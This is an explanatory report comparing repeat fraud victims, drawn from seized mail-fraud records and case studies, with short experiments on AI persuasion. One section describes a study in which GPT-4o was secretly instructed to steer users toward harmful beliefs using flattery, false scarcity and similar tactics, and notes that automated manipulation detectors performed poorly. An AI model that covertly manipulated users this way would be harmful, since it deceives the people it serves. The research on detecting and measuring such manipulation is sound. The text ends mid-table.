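# What repeat fraud victims teach about how long AI persuasion lasts

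## Repeat fraud victims and the single-session persuasion test

Some fraud victims go on losing money for years. They post cheques to claim a lottery prize that does not exist, or send money to a lover they have never met, and they keep believing the story after relatives, bank staff and police have told them the truth. Studies of AI persuasion usually cover a much shorter period. In a typical experiment, a volunteer rates a statement, exchanges a few messages with a chatbot, rates the statement again and logs off.

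Research on repeat fraud victims and experiments on AI persuasion both concern how far a persuader can change what someone thinks and does, and for how long. Fraud cases show what happens over years, but victims aren't randomly assigned to fraudsters, so it is hard to tell what the fraudster caused. The AI experiments have random assignment and control groups, but most end within an hour.

### Fraud and its repeat victims

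Fraud is deliberate deception using promises of goods, services or money that do not exist or that the offender never meant to supply. "Scam" means the same thing here. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a 2026 review of psychological research on the subject, distinguishes fraud from ordinary lying because fraud also requires the target to act. For example, a person who believes a false letter about a prize loses nothing until they send a cheque.

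In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) define mass marketing fraud as any scheme that solicits victims through mass communication, such as the post, the telephone, text messages or social media. Examples include fake sweepstakes and letters from supposed psychics. The pretext can be pleasant (a windfall, a job) or frightening (an arrest warrant, a kidnapped relative).

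In romance fraud, the offender fakes an intimate relationship and uses it to get money, often by inventing a series of emergencies. Romance-baiting, which offenders call "pig butchering", also begins with weeks or months of friendly or romantic messages, but the offender then asks the victim to invest, usually in cryptocurrency. The victim pays into an app that the offenders control, watches made-up profits grow, and faces a fee or other obstacle when trying to withdraw money.

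A chronic victim is a person whom fraudsters have defrauded many times, though there is no agreed threshold. The largest study used databases that American postal inspectors seized from four mail frauds. Its most heavily affected group, fewer than one in ten of 1,383,755 victims, had paid more than 20 times, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025). In *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had mailed money to fraudsters in 2022 and 2023, and respondents reported between 1 and 168 incidents each. Chronic victims are still a minority, and *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* reports that they tend to lose their money in small recurring sums. A bank would be unlikely to notice a single payment of that size.

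### Why surveys undercount victims

Most of what researchers know about fraud comes from asking people whether it has happened to them. Many victims answer no, some because they are ashamed. Others do not know they were defrauded, such as people who still expect a promised prize to arrive.

In 2010, AARP, the American association for people over 50, commissioned a telephone study of 723 people whose names came from law enforcement lists of confirmed fraud victims. Only 37% of those over 55 acknowledged having been defrauded, compared with 56% of the younger victims, according to Senior Housing News' *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (2011). We can't tell from these figures how many of the others were ashamed to admit the fraud and how many didn't know it had happened, since both groups would give the same answer.

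A later study comes closer to separating them. In 2021 AARP described several common scams to a national sample, without calling them scams, and asked who had spent money in them. In 2022 it asked 890 of the people who had said yes about their losses to scams, and 81% said they had had none in the period. These people had already disclosed the payments once, so a wish to hide them is a weaker explanation than it would be in a first interview, though still a possible one. AARP's researchers suggest that some respondents did not recognise the situation as a scam, some had forgotten it and some were too embarrassed to use the word.

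DeLiema and colleagues started from firmer evidence, because postal inspectors had intercepted envelopes of money on their way to fraudsters and read the return addresses. The team wrote to those households and analysed replies from 823 people aged 60 or over. More than a third reported no fraud in the past twelve months. That figure probably overstates how many victims denied being defrauded, because the inspectors supplied addresses without names, and the person who replied may not have been the person who posted the money. Some envelopes also dated from 2021 or early 2022, before the twelve months the questionnaire covered. DeLiema and colleagues still count guilt, shame and poor recall among the likely reasons for under-reporting in their data.

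Underreporting also lowers official totals. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $10 billion in fraud losses for 2023, but AARP notes that the agency later estimated that actual losses could have been as high as $158.3 billion.

The FINRA Foundation's *Addressing the Challenge of Chronic Fraud Victimization* (2021), based on interviews with victims, families and experts, starts from the hypothesis that chronic victims often do not know they are involved in a fraud and do not see themselves as victims. If so, a survey is most likely to miss the people who were persuaded most deeply. Payment records avoid this problem because they show what people did, whatever they think about it now.

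### How a single-session test works

Experiments on AI persuasion avoid part of this difficulty by taking the same rating twice and computing the change, instead of relying on people to say whether someone has influenced them. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, for example, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain for a session of about twenty minutes, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

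Each participant first chose an everyday question to ask an AI assistant, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and filled in a questionnaire on personality, values and background. Participants then saw a statement related to their question and gave it a first rating on a slider from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even at high risk, is generally beneficial. Participants also used a second slider to rate how confident they were.

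The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four groups the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had secret instructions to steer the conversation towards a goal. The goal was harmful to the user in two of these groups and beneficial in the other two. Within each pair, one version of the assistant drew on the questionnaire and the other kept its replies generic. At every turn the software offered the model three manipulation tactics, such as flattery, false scarcity or an appeal to what everyone else is doing, and the model could use one or none. In the two control groups, the assistant had instructions to stay neutral, lay out pros and cons and leave the decision to the user.

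The conversation lasted five to ten exchanges. Participants then moved the two sliders again, rated the assistant on several scales and answered an open question about whether their view had shifted. Finally, the researchers revealed the hidden goal and explained the study's purpose.

What such a design can yield is a persuasion effect, the difference in outcome between people who met the persuader and people who did not:

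Persuasion effect = average change in the persuaded group − average change in the control group

The subtraction is needed because ratings can change without a persuader. People may place a slider carelessly, think about the topic for the first time, or come round to a view in a balanced conversation. Random assignment spreads those influences evenly across the groups, so the remaining difference is the persuader's effect.

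The study's best-known result, an average absolute shift of 15.7 points in participants' ratings, is easy to misread. It counts a move in either direction as positive, and it includes the neutral control groups. If one person goes up 15 points and another goes down 15, the average absolute shift is 15 and the average change is zero. The median change in the study was close to zero, and the standardized change within participants was small, at 0.148 standard deviations. Better evidence that the steering worked is that harmful instructions roughly doubled the odds of a participant moving towards the harmful belief.

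Shen and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the human ratings. They ran four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the transcripts and compared the scores with how far each person had moved. Nearly all the correlations were indistinguishable from zero, and the best, a general rating of persuasiveness, reached only 0.137. Language models that predicted the second rating from the transcript did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. A transcript full of manipulative tactics therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the person changed their mind, and for now researchers still have to measure people directly. Even a perfect prediction would only cover a rating made minutes after the chat.

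Shen and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the shifts last for hours, days or weeks, and that they cannot tell a durable change of mind from momentary compliance. They also kept extreme and high-stakes harms out of the scenarios to protect participants. The debriefing that ethics requires would make a follow-up harder to interpret. Participants would know that the assistant had been steering them, so a later rating would mix the fading of the effect with the influence of the correction.

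### Five things a test might measure

"Persuasion" covers several outcomes that need not move together. Fake lotteries make the differences easy to see.

| Outcome | Meaning | What it looks like in a lottery fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | How favourably a person regards something | Thinking that prize draws are a sensible use of money |
| Factual belief | What a person holds to be true | Being sure that the winning cheque is on its way |
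| Trust in a source | How readily a person accepts what the source says, including on new subjects | Taking the caller's word over a daughter's |
| Behaviour | What a person does | Posting another payment |
| Dependence | Reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves the person worse off after losing the source | Waiting for the caller each day and feeling lost when the calls stop |

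People can keep acting on a belief after it weakens. A victim who has begun to doubt the prize may still pay, because stopping would mean accepting that all the earlier money is gone. A belief can also change without affecting behaviour, as when someone ends a chat slightly keener on risky investments but never makes one. Trust in the source may do more lasting damage than any single false belief, because a person who trusts the source will accept the next claim too.

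*The Hidden Puppet Master* covers the upper half of this table fairly well. Its slider statements mix attitudes with factual beliefs (one is that paid mental health tools generally work better than free practices), and after the chat participants answered an item on whether their partner had good intentions. It does not measure behaviour, though Shen and colleagues suggest willingness to pay as a possible addition. One of the hidden goals was to make the user more dependent on the assistant, but the outcome in that case was a slider on whether AI can provide emotional or mental health support. A participant could agree with that statement and never use a chatbot again. To observe dependence, a researcher would have to give people access for some time and then take it away.

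### Retention

The simplest way to add time to a persuasion test is a follow-up, a later measurement of the same people with no new persuasion in between. The result is usually easiest to read as retention:

Retention = persuasion effect at follow-up ÷ immediate persuasion effect

Suppose a chatbot moves people 10 points further than a control conversation does, and a month later the gap has shrunk to 3 points. Retention is then 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

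Both effects have to be measured in the same people. If the participants who changed their minds most are also the ones who ignore the second invitation, the later effect and the ratio will both look too small. The ratio is also meaningless when the immediate effect is tiny, because ordinary noise in the ratings can then give it almost any value. Nor does the ratio measure how large the remaining effect is. An effect of 2 points with 90% retention leaves 1.8 points, which is less than what remains in the example.

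Retention has two further limits as a guide to fraud. It is an average, while chronic victims are a small group at the far end of a distribution. A trial could show an effect that fades almost completely in most people and still include a few in whom it grew, and two ratings per person would not reliably identify them. Retention also describes what remains of one round of persuasion after the persuader stops, whereas fraudsters keep writing and calling. A victim's belief may therefore survive for years even if the effect of any single letter would wear off in a week.

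Some trials have followed up with participants after a conversation with an AI, and they have found both lasting changes and effects that mostly fade. A test that stops after one session cannot show whether effects last, and this gap is not evidence of lasting harm. The open questions are which features of chronic victimization such a test would miss, and whether those features occur at all when the persuader is an AI.

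## Four mail frauds and the people who paid more than twenty times

Mail fraud has left an unusually long record of what victims do after their first payment. American postal inspectors seized the databases of four operations that had each run for more than a decade. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, combined the databases into one history of 11,870,085 payments by 1.38 million victims between 1999 and 2018.

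Two of the frauds sold psychic readings by post, under the names Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort. The other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix Inc. (DMI), told people they had won a lottery or sweepstakes and had to pay a fee to collect. All four tracked victims with the kind of software ordinary businesses use for their customers. It logged the date and amount of each payment with the payer's name and address. The psychic frauds also asked for a date of birth, supposedly to make the reading more accurate.

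### From payments to people

Unlike survey answers, these records do not depend on what victims remember or admit. But they leave out people who never paid and any payments to other fraudsters, so a person with one payment here may have sent dozens elsewhere. They also do not show what anyone believed.

To count repeat payments, Langton and colleagues had to work out which entries belonged to the same person. The entries contained misspelt names, first names swapped with surnames, and addresses in inconsistent formats. After tidying these up, they labelled at least 100 pairs of entries in each database as the same person and another 100 as different people. They then trained a matching program on those examples and used it to sort the remaining pairs, first within each database and then across all four.

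Hand checks of random samples suggested that 0.4% of the resulting identities mixed payments from different people, and that the program had missed at least 2.9% of true matches. A missed match splits one person's history in two, so the study probably understates repeat payment slightly. The checkers also accepted apparent married couples at one address as a single victim, which has the opposite effect. A bigger loss came from DMI's records, where the researchers left out 2.8 million payments, worth $49.3 million, because they could not connect them to a name. Those payments could have come mostly from occasional payers or mostly from frequent ones.

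### Where the money came from

Some 62% of victims paid more than once. The chronic victims, those with more than 20 payments, averaged 59 each.

| Payments per person | Share of victims | Average loss | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | $22 | 3% |
| 2 to 20 | 53% | about $163 | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | $1,771 | 62% |

(The middle row comes from subtracting the other two from the study's totals.)

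The average loss across all victims was $251, which describes hardly anyone's situation well. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025), in *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat Mail Fraud Victimization*, put the chronic share more exactly at 8.8%. With that figure, the average breaks down as follows:

(0.38 × $22) + (0.532 × $163) + (0.088 × $1,771) ≈ $8 + $87 + $156 = $251

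Fewer than one in ten victims account for $156 of the $251 average loss. Without these chronic victims, the average falls to about $104. The median victim paid only twice, or roughly $50 at typical payment sizes.

Even within the chronic group, the number of payments varied widely around the average. *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams* (DeLiema and Langton, 2021), an early analysis of the same databases, reported that the 10,000 most frequent payers had each responded between 82 and 562 times. That analysis counted more than 2 million victims, so its matching must have differed from the final study's, and the exact range may have changed.

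About 81% of victims appear in just one fraud's database, and only 10% paid both a psychic and a prize fraud. If repeat victims believed any letter that arrived, more of them might have paid both kinds, though only those who received both kinds of letter could have done so. The 1% who appear in all four databases averaged 85 payments.

### Flat payments and shorter gaps

Chronic victims lost so much because they paid often, not because their individual payments were especially large. In the prize frauds, the average payment was $24 the first time, $22 the second, and $25 after the twentieth. In the psychic frauds, it rose from $20 to $32 at the second payment, then only to about $37 after many more. Chronic victims made about 61% of all payments, almost the same as their share of the revenue. The letters asked for a fee, so the flat amounts may reflect what the offenders charged more than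 what victims were willing to pay.

The average gap between payments did shrink, from 201 days between a victim's first and second payments to 20 days from the twenty-first payment onwards. These averages don't by themselves show that victims paid faster as they became more involved in the fraud.

Part of the fall may be a selection effect, because the average at each step covers only the people who got that far. Suppose one victim pays every 200 days and another pays every 20 days. Their average first gap is 110 days. Over ten years the slower victim makes only 19 payments, so the average gap before the twenty-first payment is 20 days. That is more than 80% lower, although neither person has sped up. The real frauds lasted between 13 and 18 years, and someone who consistently paid every 201 days would have needed 11 years to reach a twenty-first payment.

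Heavier mailing could also shorten the gaps between payments. The US Department of Justice (2019) alleged that Patrice Runner, who ran a Maria Duval scheme, obtained names by renting and trading mailing lists with other mail frauds. After Runner's conviction, the department said that a single payment brought the victim dozens more letters. A person who answers one letter in ten would pay about every 200 days if a letter came every 20 days. If a letter came every two days, the same person would pay about every 20 days without being any more persuadable.

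The trade in names went well beyond one scheme, and legitimate companies took part. *Personal Fraud*, by Titus and Gover, describes "mooch" lists of past victims, which fraudsters sell to one another for repeat scams or for "recovery" schemes that offer to get the lost money back. According to AARP's *Big Data Firm Helped Fraudsters Pull Off Sweepstakes, Astrology Scams*, the marketing company Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent or deceptive schemes between 2008 and 2017. Some of the data had come from other fraudulent clients.

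Such lists may help explain why payments continued after the four frauds closed. For a randomized trial of warning letters, Langton and colleagues obtained return addresses from envelopes that inspectors had intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023. Of 2,857 distinct addresses, 2,000 matched an address in the old databases. This share overstates how persistent the average victim is, since inspectors are more likely to intercept mail from people who pay often, and some homes will have changed hands. The overlap still suggests that many households were paying new fraudsters years after the old ones had closed.

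### Does one payment cause the next?

People who have paid once are more likely than others to pay again, and there are two basic explanations. One is heterogeneity, meaning that some people were always more likely to pay and the first payment merely identifies them. The other is state dependence, meaning that the first payment itself raises the chance of another. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) drew this distinction in a study of whether working now makes a married woman more likely to work later.

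The two explanations can produce exactly the same repeat rate. Imagine two towns of 1,000 people, each of whom receives two fraudulent letters.

| | Town A: heterogeneity | Town B: state dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of paying the first letter | 60% for 200 people, 10% for the other 800 | 20% for everyone |
| People who pay the first letter | 120 + 80 = 200 | 200 |
| Effect of paying | None | Raises the person's chance to 40% |
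| First-time payers who pay again | (60% of 120) + (10% of 80) = 80 | 40% of 200 = 80 |
| Repeat rate | 40% | 40% |

In both towns, people who paid the first letter are twice as likely to pay the second as the average resident was to pay the first. But preventing the first payment would reduce later payments only in Town B. Suppose the police intercept the first letter to each of the 200 people who would have paid it. When the second letter comes, those people still make 80 payments in Town A, but only 40 in Town B, where their chance of paying stays at 20%. Langton and colleagues recommend early intervention to prevent chronic victimization, and how much that would achieve depends partly on which town is more like the real world.

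A complete mailing record would help distinguish the two towns, because 15% of the people who ignored the first letter pay the second in Town A, compared with 20% in Town B. The seized databases don't record unanswered letters, so they can't support this comparison. Even a full record of both letters might not be enough, since ignoring the first could make people slightly more resistant and bring Town B's figure down to 15% too.

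Longer individual histories give more to work with. Heckman's basic approach, in simplified form, is to model each person's choice like this:

Chance of paying now = personal baseline + (δ × number of earlier payments)

If δ is zero, past payments have no effect and only the baselines differ. If δ is positive, there is state dependence. The model needs a personal baseline because an analyst who gives everyone the same one will find that past payers pay more often and will wrongly attribute the difference to δ. In the employment data, Heckman found that past work did affect later work for women past their childbearing years, but that methods with poor controls for heterogeneity greatly exaggerated the effect.

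In fraud, state dependence includes any change that a payment causes, even one outside the victim's mind. After paying, a victim may become more committed to the story, or may stay just as persuadable but receive ten times as many letters. Both count as state dependence, but only the stronger commitment is a lasting effect of persuasion on the person.

Titus and Gover knew of no data that directly addressed the question, but thought both explanations contribute. Much of their case for state dependence is that offenders approach past victims again. They also cite a national survey of 1,246 adults in which no demographic characteristic predicted whether a fraud attempt would succeed, though personal traits the survey didn't measure could still have mattered. More recently, Snyder and Golladay, in *It Happened Again*, used survey data to compare single and repeat victims of financial fraud,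 and found some support for state dependence and less for heterogeneity. This is weak evidence because the comparison lacks the long individual histories that Heckman's method needs.

### Age, and what the survival model controls for

The most detailed statistical analysis of the seized records asks a narrower question, which is whether older victims are more likely to pay again. DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2024), in *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, used a Prentice-Williams-Peterson model. This is a version of survival analysis, a family of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens, adapted for events that can happen to the same person many times. It can be written as:

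Rate of the kth payment at time t = baseline rate for kth payments at time t × exp(β × age group)

The model has a separate baseline for each payment number, so it compares a 75-year-old who has paid four times with a 55-year-old only if the 55-year-old has also paid four times. This stops the age estimate from merely reflecting that older victims have already paid more times.

The model does not show why people who have already paid more times pay again sooner. The baseline for twenty-first payments may be high because making 20 payments changed people, because only highly susceptible people got that far, or because offenders were sending them more letters. Two people with the same number of past payments can also differ in susceptibility and in how much mail they receive. To separate these influences, researchers would need a term for each person's tendency to pay and a count of the letters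 sent.

The risk of another payment varied fairly modestly with age. Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 70s and 80s had a 9% higher risk and those aged 18 to 29 had a 24% lower risk. The gaps between payments were no shorter for older victims, which DeLiema and colleagues had not expected. Older victims may have been more likely to continue paying without paying any faster.

Findings on age and falling for several kinds of scam depend on the comparison group. DeLiema and colleagues report that people in their 70s and 80s were more likely to fall for several kinds than people under 50. The later journal article, *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), compares other age groups with people in their 50s and finds higher odds for those in their 60s and 70s but lower odds for those aged 80 and over.

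Total losses differed more by age. According to the National Institute of Justice, the average victim with a known date of birth was 61 at the first payment. People in their 80s were about 15% of these victims but made 27% of the payments and suffered 30% of the losses. Dates of birth came only from the two psychic frauds, so the age results exclude prize fraud victims who had not also paid one of them.

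The missing letters limit these results too. If fraudsters wrote to older people more often, older people would make more payments even if they turned down the same proportion of letters as everyone else. The fraudsters' choice of whom to write to could also explain two smaller findings, that people with typically female first names were about 7% less likely to be repeat victims and that residents of poorer neighbourhoods were also less likely to be.

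### What a persuasion study should record

The size of a victim's first payment would have done little to show whether they would pay again. People who paid only once sent $22 on average. The average first payment among all victims was $20 in the psychic frauds and $24 in the prize frauds, so those who paid again must have started with sums of about the same size. A study has to count repeated acts to tell the two groups apart. It should also record the requests people ignored, because payments can rise when the persuader asks more often, even if people have not become easier to persuade.

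In any group, some people will score high once by chance. To check whether an extreme result lasts, researchers can pick out the most affected people in one period and measure them again later. Even if those people remain unusual, that still wouldn't prove that the earlier persuasion caused the later behaviour, since people who differed from the start could also keep differing. Researchers could test for causation by randomly assigning people to different amounts of earlier persuasion and then making the same requests of everyone.

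Results should include the upper tail as well as the average, for example the share of all payments made by the top 10% of people. The upper tail is difficult to measure with small samples. If the 10,000 heaviest payers are about 0.7% of victims, a random sample of 100 victims has roughly an even chance of containing none of them.

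## Victims who keep believing after they are told

Payment records can't show what victims thought they were paying for, so researchers have had to talk to victims and their families. These accounts are detailed but few, and they often rely on a relative's description of what the victim believed.

### The 2021 study of chronic victims

In 2020 AARP and the FINRA Foundation, the charitable arm of a body that oversees American securities firms, hired the consultancy Heart+Mind Strategies to study why some people fall for fraud repeatedly. The consultants started from a model by the behaviour researcher BJ Fogg, in which a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt occur at the same moment. They called the prompt a trigger and added a fourth element, the person's situation. In a sweepstakes fraud, the situation might be loneliness after a spouse's death, the trigger a letter promising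 a windfall, the motivation a wish to leave money to grandchildren, and the ability a bank account that nobody else checks.

In the model, people fall for fraud repeatedly mainly because of their situation. Loneliness, poor health or money trouble can last for years, so the person is in much the same condition when each new letter arrives. This is a form of heterogeneity. The consultants also describe something closer to state dependence. They say a fraud meets a need for a while, then its collapse leaves the victim in deeper despair and more open to the next fraud.

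They hypothesized that many victims trust the offender more than their own family. They also hypothesized that victims hope the current fraud will pay off or, if it doesn't, that the next offer will. If trust in one offender keeps a person paying, exposing that offender should end the payments. But a person who keeps paying out of hope could accept that one lottery was fake and still answer the next letter.

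The evidence for this is thin. The consultants reviewed the literature, interviewed staff experts and five specialists in fraud and addiction, and held two two-hour online workshops with 13 and 12 experts. They conducted only eight interviews with victims or victims' relatives and friends, and the hypotheses came from the experts and the literature before those interviews. The study had no comparison group, and many lonely or bereaved people never send money to a fraudster, so the interviews can't show that loneliness or bereavement causes repeat victimization. The model is also hard to disprove because it lists ten possible motivations, including the needs to be loved, to be helpful and to be in control, and almost everyone has at least one of them.

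The consultants had expected chronic victims to resemble addicts, but concluded that victims, unlike addicts, are probably unaware of what they are doing. Some relatives and clinicians still think the comparison with addiction or gambling fits, and part of the disagreement is about how much victims know.

### Three victims and the people who warned them

One of the eight interviews was with Anne, whose husband was a successful scientist with patents that had never made him rich. He was an extrovert who had become isolated at home in later life. He believed he had won a sweepstakes, and planned to pay for his grandchildren's education, give to charity and free Anne from worrying about money. When the family objected, he set out to prove them wrong, and Anne recalled that he became more committed "the longer this went on".

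The husband's belief seems to have grown stronger as his family challenged it, but their objections may not have been the cause. Anne's published remarks give no dates or sums, and he may also have made more payments and heard more from the fraudsters over that period. The passage of time, the payments or the contact could each have deepened his commitment, with or without the family's objections.

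AARP's *It Can Be Agony When a Loved One Is a Scam Victim* recounts how Sherri Tyson, a widow, met "Gerald" online in 2018. He was supposedly a much younger diamond magnate, and she became convinced that they were in love. She lost $350,000. Her daughter, April Helm, a radio journalist who hosts a podcast about scams, showed her evidence that Gerald was lying, asked other relatives to step in, interviewed her on the podcast and arranged a visit from federal law enforcement officers. None of it worked. Helm remembered her mother as "giddy" with love and said that she "would not admit" to being scammed, which leaves open whether Tyson had doubts that she kept to herself. Tyson died in 2020, aged 72.

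Court and regulatory records make the third case easier to follow. Shan Hanes ran Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, and should have been a difficult target. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (Engen, 2025) reports that in a 2022 interview Hanes named awareness of cryptocurrency as a top priority for the bank's board. Late that year, Hanes began buying cryptocurrency after a stranger running a romance-baiting fraud made contact online. Hanes lost about $1.16 million in personal and family money, including $60,000 from a daughter's college fund, according to the *Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) filed by Hanes's lawyer.

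Hanes then began sending the bank's money. Between May 30 and July 7, 2023, he made ten wire transfers totalling about $47.1 million, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024). The bank's total assets were about $139 million. Prosecutors said each payment led to a demand for another, to guarantee or unfreeze the earlier ones. According to court records cited in Mendoza's *A courtroom of relief* (2024), Hanes thought each transfer was the step needed to cash out, while a fake website showed him a balance of more than $200 million.

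On July 5 Hanes asked Brian Mitchell, a neighbour he knew well, to lend him $12 million for ten days and offered $1 million in return. He showed Mitchell an account that appeared to hold about $40 million. Mitchell told him that it was a scam and that he should walk away, or else fly to Hong Kong, where the money supposedly was, and collect a bank cheque. Hanes had staff wire $8 million to the fraudsters later that day and another $4.4 million two days later, according to NBC Miami's *Cryptocurrency 'pig butchering' scam wrecks Kansas bank, sends ex-CEO to prison*. About a quarter of the stolen money left the bank after Mitchell's warning.

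Later that month Hanes asked the board to borrow another $18 million to recover the losses. The directors refused, and regulators closed the bank on July 28. In January 2024 Hanes flew to Perth, Australia, to meet some of the supposed partners, and stayed in touch with them until the plane landed. He told the court that he accepted only then that they had tricked him, according to *The Cryptocurrency Scam That Turned a Small Town Against Itself* (2025). A judge sentenced him to 293 months in prison for embezzlement.

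This account may not be accurate. By the time Hanes spoke in court, his lawyer was arguing for a shorter sentence partly on the grounds that Hanes had been deceived. Federal Reserve staff who interviewed him twice in the week the bank failed found his explanations unreliable. He had also lied to colleagues and to Mitchell about where the money came from, though he could have lied about stealing it and still believed the investment was real. He also told Mitchell something slightly different from what he told the court. According to Mitchell, Hanes thought the money was recoverable until his arrest, which came after the trip to Perth, and said that another two months would have been enough.

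### What might keep a belief in place

Researchers and clinicians have proposed several mechanisms, mostly as expert opinion on cases like these. Each would produce a different pattern. The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms, and none of the three cases tests them properly.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Sunk cost | People who have lost more are harder to stop, and a refund would loosen the belief |
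| Self-justification | People who have defended the story openly, or who pride themselves on their judgement, hold out longest |
| Explanations supplied in advance | Objections the offender predicted have little effect, but unexpected evidence does |
| Trust in the source | The victim accepts the offender's claims on new subjects, and loses all of these beliefs together if the trust breaks |
| Shame | The victim admits more in private than in front of family |
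| Cognitive decline | The victim has new trouble with other tasks too, and may accept a correction and then forget it |

Sunk cost is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Marti DeLiema, who worked on the mail fraud studies, told AARP that it may influence some victims. Hanes's case may be an example, but his only mistake may have been believing the account was real. If $12 million really would have released $40 million, paying it would have made financial sense however much he had already lost. Sunk cost is a better explanation when the victim pays more than the expected return could justify.

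The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, also speaking to AARP, says the obstacle is the victim's self-image. People who think of themselves as capable must either admit the fraud and feel ashamed, or ignore it and keep feeling good. This could explain why a distinguished scientist would argue harder as his family pressed him. It also suggests that flatly contradicting victims may do harm. In the psychiatry podcast *A Scam for Every Woman, Child, and Man* (Newsome and Aiken, 2025), the counsellor Cathy Wilson recommends asking questions that let people work out the fraud for themselves. She bases this advice on clinical experience, not on a trial.

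The best-known evidence that contradiction can strengthen a belief is now in doubt. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a great flood and rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, they wrote, the members became more fervent and began to recruit. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) concludes that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its attempts to win converts stopped. Kelly drew partly on Festinger's papers, which became available in early 2025, and found evidence that the researchers had manipulated the group. Riecken gained high status in it as "Brother Henry", according to an article excerpted on the history site Bunk.

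In a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, Kelly adds that scholars who later studied other groups whose predicted apocalypses failed generally did not find what Festinger's team had reported. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news article on the dispute, notes that some people think the new criticisms don't completely overturn the older work. Self-justification may still affect individual fraud victims, but the team's book is no longer good support for a general rule that people believe more firmly after events prove them wrong.

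Offenders can also weaken a warning before the victim hears it. Joyce, a victim in the FINRA Foundation study, had an online suitor who said he was too embarrassed to meet her family because they knew he had borrowed money from her. That gave her an innocent explanation for his avoiding them, which should have looked suspicious.

The effect of such preparation can be worked out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

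New odds that he is genuine = old odds × (chance of this evidence if he is genuine ÷ chance of it if he is a fraud)

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her partner is genuine, which is odds of 9 to 1. She thinks her daughter would object to 10% of genuine partners and 90% of frauds. If the daughter objects, the odds fall to 9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1, or 1 to 1, and the woman is now 50% sure. But suppose the partner has already convinced her that jealous children object to nearly everyone, so she expects an objection 90% of the time whether or not he is genuine. The odds are then 9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.9) = 9, or 9 to 1, and she stays 90% sure. Her reasoning is equally sound in both cases. To make her less sure in the second case, the daughter would need evidence that the partner hasn't explained away, such as proof that he is in a different country from the one he claims.

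Trust in the offender may have made that preparation work, but it can't be the whole explanation for people who move on to a different fraudster. A general weakness for persuasion can't be the whole explanation either. In *The psychology of scams* (2009), a study for the UK's consumer regulator, the Office of Fair Trading, University of Exeter psychologists suggested that chronic victims may be exceptionally persuadable, but doubted that this was the complete explanation. If anyone could easily persuade these victims, a daughter or a police officer could too. Tyson resisted both her daughter and federal officers, so she must have given Gerald's word more weight than theirs.

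Shame may keep victims quiet more than it keeps them believing. According to Wilson, people feel intense shame, grief and anger once they are certain it was a scam, and fear of judgement then stops them from asking for help. Someone who feels this way might deny the fraud to relatives but have no reason to send more money, unless they hoped to win back the losses before anyone found out.

The FINRA Foundation study lists pushing relatives away, growing secrecy and refusing other explanations as warning signs of cognitive decline. These signs are weak on their own, because someone with a healthy memory could behave the same way out of shame or because the offender told them to. Decline also seems unlikely to explain Hanes's case, since he was in his early fifties and worked for an insurance company for several months after the bank closed. The Exeter psychologists found that vulnerable people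 did not seem to be poor decision-makers in general, and that victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did. That difference is partly because many non-victims throw such letters away unread.

### Belief, hope and refusal to admit

So far this report has used "belief" for several states of mind that look alike to a worried relative. One victim may be sure that the prize is real. Another may think it probably isn't but hope to be lucky. Others half-believe and avoid examining their doubts, or know the truth and refuse to say so.

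The Exeter psychologists found signs of both hope and half-belief. Some of the victims they interviewed had seen that something was wrong with the offer but treated it as a long-odds gamble, because the prize was so large compared with the payment. Simple arithmetic shows how little belief such a gamble needs. If the only aim is to come out ahead on average, a payment is worth making when the chance of winning is higher than this:

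Break-even chance = payment ÷ prize

A $25 fee for a $1 million prize breaks even if the chance of winning is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. Even someone who paid 59 such fees, the average among chronic victims of the four mail frauds, would break even with a 0.15% chance. A person could be 99% sure that the lottery was fake and still see the fees as a good bet, and their error would be giving a fraudulent lottery any chance at all.

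The same sum gives a much higher figure for Hanes. Borrowing $12 million to release $40 million needs a 30% chance of success to break even, before counting the $1 million promised to the lender. He may not have been that confident, though, because by July 2023 he had already taken tens of millions of dollars from the bank. Someone facing ruin and prison either way might take even a very small chance of putting the money back.

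Half-belief is harder to establish. The Exeter psychologists were struck that some victims had avoided telling family or friends about their decision to respond. The psychologists wrote that it was almost as if part of these victims knew the decision was unwise and feared that another person would confirm it. But most of the interviews took place after the victims had learned the truth, when they may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. Families and victims in the FINRA Foundation study said that many victims kept the secret, at least at first, because they wanted to surprise their loved ones with the money. Some offenders also demand secrecy, so hiding the payments doesn't show that a victim had doubts.

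A single rating is not enough to tell these people apart. Suppose a researcher asks five people who received a prize letter to rate, from 0 to 100, how true the statement "I have won this prize" is.

| State of mind | Private estimate that the prize is real | Rating given | Response to the next request for a fee |
|---|---|---|---|
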